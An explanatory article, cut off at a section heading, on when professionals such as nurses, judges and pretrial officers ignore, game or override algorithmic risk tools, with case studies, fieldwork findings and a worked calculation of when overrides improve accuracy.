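# When professionals override algorithms: safeguard or source of error as AI becomes more accurate than experts

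## What it means for professionals to buffer an algorithm

Doctors, judges, caseworkers and engineers now do much of their work with the help of an algorithm's predictions or recommendations, though in most of these settings they still make the final decision. Professionals buffer an algorithm when they limit its effect on their work by ignoring it, delaying action on it, adjusting the information that goes into it, or criticising it openly. Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) describes such "buffering strategies" in newsrooms and criminal courts. It is an open question whether buffering protects people from bad systems or makes good ones less effective, and it is harder to answer once an AI system is more accurate than the person checking it.

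A case from an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, illustrates buffering in practice. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital, was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and the protocol called for intravenous fluids immediately. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that the fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

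The story appears in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* and rests on Hart's own account; the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. The article leaves open whether the woman had sepsis. Even if the flag was correct about the infection, the fluids could still have been the wrong treatment for her.

### Overrides, silent buffering and nominal sign-off

Hart's refusal was an override, a single decision by a person to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Overrides are the easiest kind of buffering to study because software often logs them, but much buffering leaves no such record. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. The tool estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, but the judge sees only a small text box. It reads "Additional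 Information" for low- and high-risk defendants, to suggest that a background report might help, and "NA" for everyone else. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it. A judge who never looks at the box has not rejected a recommendation, so this kind of buffering does not count as an override.

Staff can also change the score itself. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) cites research on administrators who adjust risk scores to match their own preconceptions about an offender. The final score and the decision then agree, so the staff appear to have followed the algorithm.

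Nominal sign-off means recording human approval without really examining the case. On paper, it looks the same as approval from a colleague who studied the case and agreed with the system, or from one who disagreed but reluctantly complied. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes an oncology nurse, Melissa Beebe, who received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. She was sure the alert was wrong. She still drew the patient's blood, which could expose him to infection, because she understood that overriding the alert required a physician's approval and that she could face discipline if she was mistaken. The test came back negative.

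UC Davis disputed her account of the rules, telling the Journal that the protocol was a recommendation and that nurses who override an algorithm face no discipline unless they blatantly breach standards of care. Still, a nurse at the bedside acts on what she believes the rules are. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a union with a stake in the matter, 24% reported that AI had prompted them towards choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17% said they were free to override the algorithm, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models the same pressure on judges. A judge who fears the repercussions of releasing someone the algorithm recommends jailing may follow the recommendation despite knowing relevant facts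 that the algorithm lacks.

So a log entry marked "accepted" may reflect agreement, inattention or fear. Entries marked "overridden" are similarly ambiguous. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, counted a clinical reminder as accepted when the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it highlighted. Under that rule, a doctor who closed the reminder and ordered the same test another way would count as having refused it.

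### A worked example with 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 50 will develop sepsis. A model gives each patient a risk score and sends an alert when the score is above a threshold. It sends 200 alerts, 40 for patients who will develop sepsis and 160 for patients who will not. The other 10 patients who will develop sepsis get no alert.

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 160 times but would miss all 40 patients the model had correctly flagged. An override rate of 80% therefore doesn't show whether a nurse is using excellent judgment or none.

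AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The 50 patients who will develop sepsis and the 950 who will not form 47,500 possible pairs. If the patient who will develop sepsis has the higher score in 42,750 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the model is then used on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 will develop sepsis, and it flags the same proportions of sick and healthy patients as before. It finds 8 of the 10 and raises about 167 false alarms. The AUROC is still 0.90, so a vendor can quote that figure truthfully while a nurse truthfully complains that more than nineteen alerts in twenty are wrong.

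Neither the AUROC nor the positive predictive value is enough to decide whether anyone should use the model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful. They give the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but clinicians following the model would not offer advanced surgery to a woman at extremely high risk. A low positive predictive value may also result from a deliberate choice. Clinicians using this model often operate when the estimated risk is at least 10%, accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every necessary one because missing a cancer is much worse.

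People who receive many false alerts start to pay less attention to alerts, which is called alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues review earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, often with good reason. Their own study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in New York from 2010 to 2013 to separate two explanations: overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort, and desensitisation, in which any alert loses its force as it grows familiar. The results supported overload. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% drop. Acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time. The associations come from comparing clinicians, so they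 do not prove that cutting alerts would restore attention, but they suggest that hospitals have some control over the problem.

Fatigue can also lead clinicians to override alerts without judging them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how dismissing false alerts can become automatic, so that clinicians overlook the true ones too. Clinicians who dismiss alerts automatically examine the patient no more closely than those who approve everything.

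In people's judgments, bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist said that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose that a flagged patient's true risk of sepsis is 20%, and that one nurse puts it at 10% and another at 50%. Their average is 30%, so the bias is 10 percentage points. Each nurse is 20 points from that average, so the noise is 20. The mean squared error is 100 plus 400, or 500, and most of it comes from noise. People tend to underestimate noise. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the actual figure was around 55%.

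### Safeguard or source of error

In the safeguard view, buffering means using human judgment to catch what the system misses. Hart's catheter is a typical example. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. Professionals may also compensate for arbitrariness in the algorithm itself, since two equally good models can disagree about the same person.

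Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested for this at a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomised which model's score the admissions officers saw. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This is reassuring for anyone worried that an arbitrary choice of model might decide who gets in. But the result would look much the same if the officers had ignored the scores, including any useful information in them. Lee and colleagues think that officers treated the score as one input among many. Admissions has no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether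 this led to better decisions.

Others see the freedom to override an algorithm as a source of error. If the system is good, each override is a chance for noise, bias and self-interest to get back into the decision. Kahneman's example is federal sentencing in the United States, where guidelines rather than an algorithm constrained judges. After the guidelines became advisory in 2005, noise returned to roughly its earlier level, and, he added, the judges were happier. Bias can return the same way. Pruss cites research from Kentucky in which judges ignored a tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. She also cites fieldwork in which police and legal professionals resisted tools that could monitor their performance. A desire to avoid monitoring has little to do with whether decisions are accurate.

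Delay can also be harmful. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports on TREWS, a sepsis warning system. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to a first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter than for the comparison patients. The study adjusted for how sick patients were, though staff may simply have confirmed the obvious cases faster.

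Buffering can be both a safeguard and a source of error in the same office. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, advisors draw out information from students that the algorithm lacks and base their help on it. The paper also notes that people with extra information still often misjudge when to defer to the algorithm and when to override it.

### What "more accurate than experts" can mean

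An AI system may beat experts on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with agreed answers. The experts usually get the same written file as the AI, which makes the comparison fair but means they don't see the patient. Such a benchmark therefore cannot measure the value of private information, which is what experts know that isn't in the file.

A system may instead do well on past cases from real institutions, but how well depends heavily on whose cases they are. Internal validation tests a model on data from the population that its developers used to build it. External validation is a harder test that uses people from a different place, period or setting. Results can drop sharply between sites. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) cites an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 for the Epic sepsis model in one validation and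 0.63 in another.

In live use, a system is useful if it helps staff make better decisions. UC Davis Health piloted a wearable sensor called BioButton, which alerted nurses to changes in vital signs. According to Beebe, who worked on the unit, nurses spotted deterioration in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital dropped it, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Even a correct alert doesn't improve a decision if the nurse already knows what it reports. Staff can also make a model more useful than its raw alerts would be. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency department nurses received the alerts and chose to pass about 55% of them on to a physician. Deaths fell, and the researchers suspect that this filtering helped, but they did not test it.

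Accuracy also depends on which outcome is being predicted. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission switched its tool from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction, after critics argued that arrest is a poor measure of crime and reflects racial profiling by police. A judge could predict one of those outcomes less accurately than the tool and the other more accurately. In the admissions experiment, the models learned from past admissions data, so a perfect score would have meant perfect agreement with earlier committees. Such a model cannot be shown to surpass the experts, because their decisions are the standard it is measured against. Some overrides are also value judgments rather than predictions. Lee and colleagues recount that judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. The judges may have accepted the forecast but considered youth a reason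 for mercy.

Where there is an outcome that everyone accepts, we need evidence on whether overrides fall on the right cases, whether that changes as accuracy rises, and whether the checking lasts. In the example of 1,000 patients, if nurses dismiss half of the 200 alerts and choose only false ones, they miss no patients who need care and double the positive predictive value to 40%. If they dismiss half at random, they miss 20 of the 40 patients who need care and spare 80 others a needless work-up. With a better model that gives 60 alerts, 48 of them correct, dismissing half at random misses 24 patients and spares only 6, so careless overriding does far more harm. Careful nurses could still find 12 false alerts, but they now see four correct alerts for every false one and have less reason to look closely. If they stop looking, their approvals become nominal sign-off. The hospital would see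 the override rate fall, but it would see the same if the nurses were still checking every patient and the model had improved.

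## Fieldwork on why professionals work around algorithms

Override logs contain little information about people's reasons, so sociologists and anthropologists have watched professionals at work and interviewed them about what they do with the algorithm's output.

### Newsrooms and criminal courts

Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms between 2011 and 2015, three in Paris and two in New York. From 2015 she also gathered material on four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, according to Stanford University's *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*. She interviewed reporters, editors, judges, defence lawyers and probation officers. The newsrooms had programs such as Chartbeat, which tracks in real time how many people visit each article, how long they stay and how often they share it. The courts had risk-assessment tools,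 which use a defendant's criminal record and social background to estimate the chance of reoffending or missing a court date.

In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin found a similar gap between the intended and actual effects of algorithms in newsrooms and criminal courts, despite the higher stakes in court. She calls this gap "decoupling". Newsroom managers installed traffic dashboards on every journalist's computer and described their organisations as data-driven, but some of the writers never opened them. Many judges and prosecutors didn't use their tools either.

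The idea comes from organisation theory. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them of a modern, rational organisation, whether or not the procedures help with the work. Since following them closely might get in the way, the organisation keeps them on paper and lets staff do the job as they see fit. On this account, a court could buy a risk tool to look objective, and its managers might not mind much if judges ignored it. Low use would then be weak evidence about the tool's quality. Decoupling also weakens a tool's effects, whether good or bad. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a case in which judges' departures from a risk tool reduced some of its potential harms and some of its potential benefits.

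Christin identified three buffering strategies: foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Foot-dragging means using the tool as little as possible without refusing outright. One writer could see all the traffic statistics but found them stressful and tried not to dwell on them. A former prosecutor offered open critique, telling Christin that a tool's output is only as good as its input, and that the input was controversial.

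Gaming means manipulating the system to get the result one wants. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) gives an example from interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there interview people who have just been arrested, fill in a risk assessment and recommend that the court release or detain them. One officer described going back to change the entries for employment and drug history when a defendant was close to the cut-off, to see whether the recommendation changed. The officer would sometimes keep the more favourable version if it seemed legitimate.

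The political scientist Michael Lipsky called officers like this street-level bureaucrats in his 1980 book Street-Level Bureaucracy. He argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers have too many cases and too few resources to apply every rule in full. They ration their time and take shortcuts, and for the people they deal with, those habits become the policy. Brayne and Christin compared police departments with criminal courts and concluded that predictive tools move discretion over how to apply rules to less visible and less accountable parts of an organisation.

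Virginia's state guidelines tell pretrial officers not to override more than 15% of the tool's recommendations, and each formal override needs a written justification. Some officers get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without recording an override. Elsewhere, in a jurisdiction with no formal override policy, the head of pretrial services took cake to the judges' meetings and found a way to add her supervisors' own narratives to the case documents.

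Not every workplace limits its software's influence on daily work. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, recalls that some newsrooms dismissed audience figures as "vanity metrics" while others welcomed them as democratic feedback. Separate newsroom research in *Data-Driven Editorial?* also found that an analytics tool's effect depended on the organisation using it. Police departments, which are more hierarchical than courts, applied their predictive tools more strictly. Judges don't always resist algorithms either. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores. In the same survey, 79% said they always or often decided in line with the scores, so at least some judges regularly follow them without regularly agreeing with them.

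### Sepsis Watch at Duke

At Duke University's hospital, nurses acted as a buffer for an algorithm to make it work. Sepsis Watch is a deep learning system that scores emergency patients every hour for their risk of sepsis. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built it and brought it into use in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. They had an interest in its success, but their account also draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation from a study by an independently funded anthropologist. Madeleine Clare Elish, a co-author, had already written about the tool's development in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018).

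The hospital's earlier sepsis alert system had produced a pop-up more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The designers of the new system chose not to send alerts to the emergency doctors. Instead, a nurse from the rapid response team, which deals with patients who are deteriorating, watched the results on an iPad. High-risk patients appeared in red and those who already met the criteria for sepsis in black. The nurse phoned the doctor in charge of each patient, and the doctor decided whether to treat. The nurse could move the patient to a list marked "Screened" or "Treatment" only after that conversation.

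At the threshold the team chose, the positive predictive value was 20%. The nurses also couldn't explain individual scores, because the designers hadn't tried to make the model interpretable. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion, and that she had no good answer when they asked why the AI had flagged a patient. The calls also upset the usual relationship between doctors and nurses, which PS News (2023) reports was a major issue in the Duke research.

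In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' efforts to deal with this "repair work", meaning mending the social norms and flows of information that a new technology disrupts. The nurses used what they knew about the team's schedules, as Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* recounts. They also thought about how to present a risk score to a doctor, and handled the feelings and professional rank involved. Little of this would show up in the app, which tracked where each patient ended up but not the effort it took to persuade the doctor.

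The nurses were buffering in the sense that they stood between the algorithm and the doctors and limited its direct effect on them. But they weren't refusing to use it. They had been told to call about every high-risk or septic patient, and their tact made doctors more likely to listen. The indifferent doctors were much closer to Christin's foot-draggers.

A model can rank patients very well and still need a lot of human repair work before anyone acts on it, as Sepsis Watch did. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 205,005 emergency visits at another health system and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. Some of the original developers took part, so the test wasn't fully independent. Sendak and colleagues suspect that clinicians trusted the model too much early in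 the pilot and adjusted later, so experience may not simply have made staff more trusting.

### Which motives track the algorithm's errors

Buffering works as a safeguard if people do it more often when the algorithm is wrong than when it is right. Whether they do depends partly on why they buffer, and researchers have found several reasons in fieldwork.

Knowledge of context is the most promising reason for overriding an algorithm. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023, and watched hearings in one of them. A judge he calls Garcia complained that risk scores left out juvenile records, victims and weapons. In one hearing, a public defender asked her to release a man with a low score. She interrupted and ordered his detention because the case involved an extended magazine (one that holds more ammunition than normal), which the score did not take into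 account.

Garcia also dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with about 0.1 gram of crack cocaine, on the grounds that it reflected a long criminal history. The tools in all four courts already counted age and criminal history, so apart from the tiny quantity of the drug, she was mostly reweighting facts the algorithm already had. She may have been right, but a model built on a very large number of past cases should have an advantage in weighing known facts. Professionals can use the word "context" both for overrides like this one and for those based on information the algorithm lacks.

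Officials' fear of blame depends more on publicity than on whether they made an error. Judges in one county spoke of the local newspaper rule, which meant avoiding any decision that might put them in the next day's paper. A released defendant who hurts someone makes the news, while a person jailed unnecessarily usually doesn't. Esthappan found that judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested. A Virginia pretrial officer told Riley of never recommending bond for people charged with child sex offences because of the "optics", even though they often have no criminal record. Another opposed release in rape cases and preferred to leave any leniency to the judge, so that a later crime couldn't "come back on pretrial". These overrides depend on the charge rather than on whether the tool has misjudged the individual, and they add bias because they all push towards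 detention.

The same fear can make people agree with an algorithm. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited the risk score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Because citing a score can deflect blame for an unpopular release, judges may cite it when it supports their decision and say "despite the risk score" when it doesn't.

Professionals also work around algorithms to protect their autonomy and status. In one courtroom Christin studied, judges saw the scores as a form of supervision and a threat of deskilling (the loss of their own unaided ability), and effectively ignored them. Christin reports that police and legal professionals feared algorithms might eventually replace them. These worries don't depend on whether a score is correct in a given case. If anything, an accurate tool threatens an expert's standing more than an inaccurate one, so this kind of resistance could grow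 as the technology improves.

Dislike of surveillance can also lead professionals to work around algorithms. Predictive policing software gathers data on officers as well as on crime, and Riley cites research in which police interfered with patrol car antennas to stop managers from listening to their conversations.

Workload mostly adds noise. Judge Brown said he wanted to know what lay behind a high score, but if he had just run into court without preparing, he would open the file and go straight to the number. The defendant's chance of a careful look therefore depended on how busy the judge was. Workload can also prevent a score from being produced. Virginia pretrial officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid arranging one. Without the interview there is no score, and a public defender told Riley that courts hold the supposed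 lack of cooperation against the defendant.

Some overrides reflect a different goal. Several Virginia officers thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home, and one worried that a homeless daily heroin user would die if released. Her idea of public safety included harm to the defendant, which risk tools generally aren't designed to predict. Riley points out that another officer with similar concerns might recommend release and drug counselling for the same defendant.

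### What interviews and observation can establish

Fieldwork is good for finding what records leave out. An audit of Virginia's override rates would show only completed assessments. It wouldn't reveal that one officer had been trying out different answers, or that two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether 20 or 30 hours of work a week counted as employment.

People's explanations of their own behaviour are less reliable. Knowledge of context is the most respectable reason to give an interviewer, so interviews may well overstate it. The admissions about optics and newspapers are more convincing because they don't flatter the speakers. Esthappan's 27 judges were 44% of those handling pretrial hearings in the four courts, a high share for such a guarded profession, but the others may have used the scores differently. Christin notes that ethnographers can only study places that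 let them in, and that two researchers with different backgrounds would not collect the same data in the same place.

Much of this evidence also concerns tools that produce a score or a recommendation. A judge can leave a risk score unread and carry on with the hearing, so foot-dragging keeps the algorithm out of the decision. Professionals face a different choice with generative AI. Scientific American reports that health systems now use AI to listen to patient visits and write clinical notes. A doctor who gets a draft note has to correct it, replace it or sign it. Signing is the quickest, so a doctor who puts little effort into the draft lets the AI's text into the record.

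The larger problem is that these studies seldom measure whether overrides led to better outcomes. Riley cites research on child welfare in which caseworkers' overrides may have improved accuracy, and research on courts in which judges' overrides disadvantaged Black defendants. In interviews, both groups could be equally sincere in describing their overrides as professional judgment. Even a careful observer in Garcia's courtroom couldn't have checked whether she was right to detain the man with the extended magazine, because nobody could see whether he would have been rearrested if she had followed the score.

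## When an override improves a decision

A professional's judgment is easier to check when the outcome becomes known whatever the prediction was. Psychologists and sociologists have collected such cases since the 1920s to compare professionals with simple formulas, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. A person who is less accurate than an algorithm overall can still improve on its decisions by overriding it in the right cases, but the more accurate the algorithm is, the more selective that person has to be.

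### Clinical and statistical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl set out the dispute between clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence informally, and statistical prediction, in which a table or equation combines it by a fixed rule. Both can use the same evidence, and a formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient seems withdrawn. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) notes that he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

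The sociologist Ernest Burgess made the earliest comparison in 1928, when he studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable for each man. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, only one offended again. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man.

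Extra information doesn't always help the professional. In a 1943 study, an equation predicted college grades from only an aptitude test and the student's high school record. Counsellors had both of these plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did and men's grades less well.

William Grove and colleagues later conducted a meta-analysis of 136 studies of this kind, published in full in 2000. They counted a method as clearly better if its advantage was at least equivalent to being right 60% of the time rather than 50%. By that standard, the formula was better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the professionals were better in eight. Most of the studies gave the professionals all the information the formula had and more, and none gave the formula more information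 than the professionals. Experience and training made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians did best, but the eight studies in which professionals were better had nothing obvious in common.

Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition once predictions are judged by their average success. Suppose that 100 patients have identical files and 70 of them will recover. A formula that predicts recovery for all of them is right 70 times. A doctor who instead picks 30 patients by instinct and predicts that they won't recover will be right only about 58 times if the instinct is no better than chance. The doctor can beat the formula only with information that isn't in the files and helps show which patients will recover.

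The argument applies to the best possible formula, and the one a judge is given may be much worse. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. The paper estimates that following the tool every time would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, in particular by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

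### Broken legs

Meehl's example of private information is now known as the broken-leg case. A sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would still use the 84% estimate. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but many different rare facts together may affect a sizeable group of people.

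Grove and Meehl accept all this but think that professionals see far too many broken legs. They argue that the clinician and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so if clinicians were right more than half the time when they disagreed, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. The studies show that they aren't, which means their departures from the formula can't usually be right.

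This doesn't prove that clinicians are bad at recognising real broken legs. Grove and Meehl point out that many disagreements have nothing to do with special facts. The clinician may give the wrong weight to facts already in the formula, as Judge Garcia may have done with the 62-year-old's criminal history, or weigh them differently from one day to the next. A few valid overrides could be hidden among many such disagreements, and telling clinicians to stop making exceptions might then make their predictions worse. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated valid overrides from the other disagreements. They suggested that clinicians generally follow the formula and set a high threshold for departing from it.

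People overestimate how often an unusual fact (a "broken leg") justifies an override. Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that people "mark where they hit, and not where they miss". A nurse who catches a dangerous mistake will tell the story for years, but a needless override may leave no trace. Almost every case also has something unusual about it if one looks closely, and an unusual fact can be vivid without being informative. In bail decisions, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

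Even an expert who spots every real broken leg can do harm by seeing others that aren't there. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain a decisive fact that makes the algorithm wrong, and the expert catches all 10. She also thinks she sees such a fact in 5% of the other cases, or about 50. If the algorithm is right in 90% of those 50, her overrides spoil about 45 correct outputs and fix about 5 errors by luck, which brings the total she fixes to about 15.

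The professor's cast is a good reason to override because anyone can see it, and it is nearly certain that a person in a hip cast can't easily go out. Adam Hart's reason for refusing to give fluids was nearly as strong, since he could see the dialysis catheter and the danger was basic physiology. The extended magazine in Garcia's other case was equally a matter of fact, but how far it raised the chance of a new crime is a statistical question that a judge's impression can't settle.

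Developers can also give a model information that only the professionals had before. If nurses keep overriding sepsis alerts for dialysis patients and turn out to be right, developers can add dialysis to the model. The overrides that remain useful will then depend on facts that are too rare, too new or too hard to record to have been added.

### The condition for a yes-or-no decision

The point at which overriding starts to help is easy to calculate when there are only two possible answers. Overriding a wrong output then makes it right, and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Let e be the algorithm's error rate, s the share of its errors that the expert overrides, and f the share of its correct outputs that the expert overrides. The expert corrects s·e of all cases and spoils f·(1 − e), so

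change in accuracy = s·e − f·(1 − e).

Overriding improves accuracy only if

s/f > (1 − e)/e.

The left side measures how well the expert tells wrong outputs from right ones. An expert with an s/f of 5 is five times as likely to override an error as a correct output. The right side is the odds that the algorithm is correct, which are about 2.3 to 1 at 70% accuracy, 9 to 1 at 90% and 99 to 1 at 99%.

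Suppose an expert overrides half of the algorithm's errors (s = 0.5) and a tenth of its correct outputs (f = 0.1). These numbers are invented, but an expert with these rates would have real skill.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs spoiled per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after overrides | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 70 | 78% | 68% |
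| 83.3% | 83 | 83 | 83.3% | 50% |
| 90% | 50 | 90 | 86% | 36% |
| 99% | 5 | 99 | 89.6% | 5% |

The expert is equally skilled in every row. She raises accuracy by eight percentage points with the weakest algorithm and lowers it by more than nine with the best. Her overrides stop helping once the algorithm is right about 83% of the time, because above that level it makes too few errors for her corrections to offset the correct outputs she changes. The last column shows the positive predictive value of her overrides, which must exceed 50% for them to improve accuracy. Grove and Meehl applied the same test to clinicians.

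Her employer might not notice the change, because accuracy after her overrides still rises, from 78% to 89.6%, as the algorithm improves from 70% to 99%. The employer could see how much the overrides reduce accuracy only by comparing these results with the algorithm's own. If she keeps rejecting a tenth of correct outputs, the final accuracy can never exceed 90%, however good the algorithm becomes.

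If she still caught half of the 99% accurate algorithm's errors, she could override no more than about one in 200 of its correct outputs and still be useful. In practice, her habits would probably change as the algorithm improved, and she might check less carefully.

Whether an expert should be able to override an algorithm depends on more than which of them is more accurate overall. If a doctor who is 80% accurate overrides a 90% accurate algorithm every time she disagrees with it, the final decisions are always her own, and accuracy falls to 80%. But if she overrides it only when she has strong evidence that the algorithm lacks, the two together could do better than 90%. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

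### When some mistakes cost more than others

Missing sepsis is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, but the calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. With the 99% algorithm, the expert corrects 5 errors in 1,000 cases and needlessly overrides 99 correct outputs. If each of those 5 errors would have done 20 times as much harm as a needless override, she prevents 100 units of harm and causes 99. She roughly breaks even again, although only one override in 21 is right.

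This defence works only for overrides that risk the less harmful mistake. Suppose that sending a sick patient home does 20 times as much harm as treating a healthy one. A doctor who treats people the algorithm has cleared can treat many healthy patients for each sick one she finds and still do more good than harm. A doctor who sends home people the algorithm has flagged risks the more harmful mistake. If 99% of the flags are correct and she catches half of the false ones, her overrides do more good than harm only if she dismisses fewer than about one correct flag in 4,000. A hospital could therefore reasonably make it easy for a nurse to add a check and hard for her to cancel one.

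The system's designers may also have already accounted for how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a well-designed system raises the alarm whenever the risk is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A clinician who then adds more caution because missed cases are so serious is counting that harm twice.

People can also disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues assign separate weights to unnecessary cash bail and to releasing someone who goes on to offend, so that readers can compare judges and algorithms under different values. An official who fears bad press may in effect give the most weight to the damage a release could do to his own career. His overrides could then serve his own interests while making the court's decisions worse.

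### Overrides as insurance

Overriding can also protect people when the algorithm breaks. A hospital might change how it records laboratory results, for example, so that the model misreads them. Suppose an algorithm that normally gets 1% of cases wrong suddenly gets 60% wrong. An expert with the same habits as before would correct 300 errors in 1,000 cases and spoil 40 correct outputs, raising accuracy by 26 percentage points. When the algorithm works normally, her overrides lower accuracy by 9.4 points. If all mistakes are equally serious, her overrides do more good than harm only if the algorithm is broken more than about 27% of the time, and few hospitals would keep a system that failed so often.

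Her overrides are much easier to justify as insurance against a broken algorithm when the errors she catches are serious. If each error does 10 times as much harm as a needless override, her overrides still do slightly more harm than good when the algorithm is working normally, but they are worthwhile overall if it is broken at least about 1.6% of the time. That could justify them in a system that makes life-and-death decisions and might fail without warning.

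The argument for overrides is weaker when an algorithm gets worse slowly. Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. If the 99% algorithm declines to 85%, the expert's overrides still do slightly more harm than good, because in 1,000 cases she corrects 75 errors but overturns 85 correct outputs. Retraining the algorithm would help far more than overriding it.

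Overrides also work as insurance only if the expert can still recognise errors when the system fails. Recht observes that if new cases turn out completely differently from past ones, the clinician cannot predict them any better than the formula can. In the first weeks of an unfamiliar epidemic, a doctor may be no better than the model at judging which patients will deteriorate. She would be much more useful if the model failed because of a software fault, since her own knowledge would still apply.

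The hospital could still learn from her overrides that something is wrong. She normally overrides about 10% of outputs, but after the breakdown she overrides about 34%. A manager tracking that rate could notice the jump and switch the system off. The hospital could get the same warning without giving her the final decision on each case, by asking her to record her disagreements.

### Shared errors and the wrong outcome

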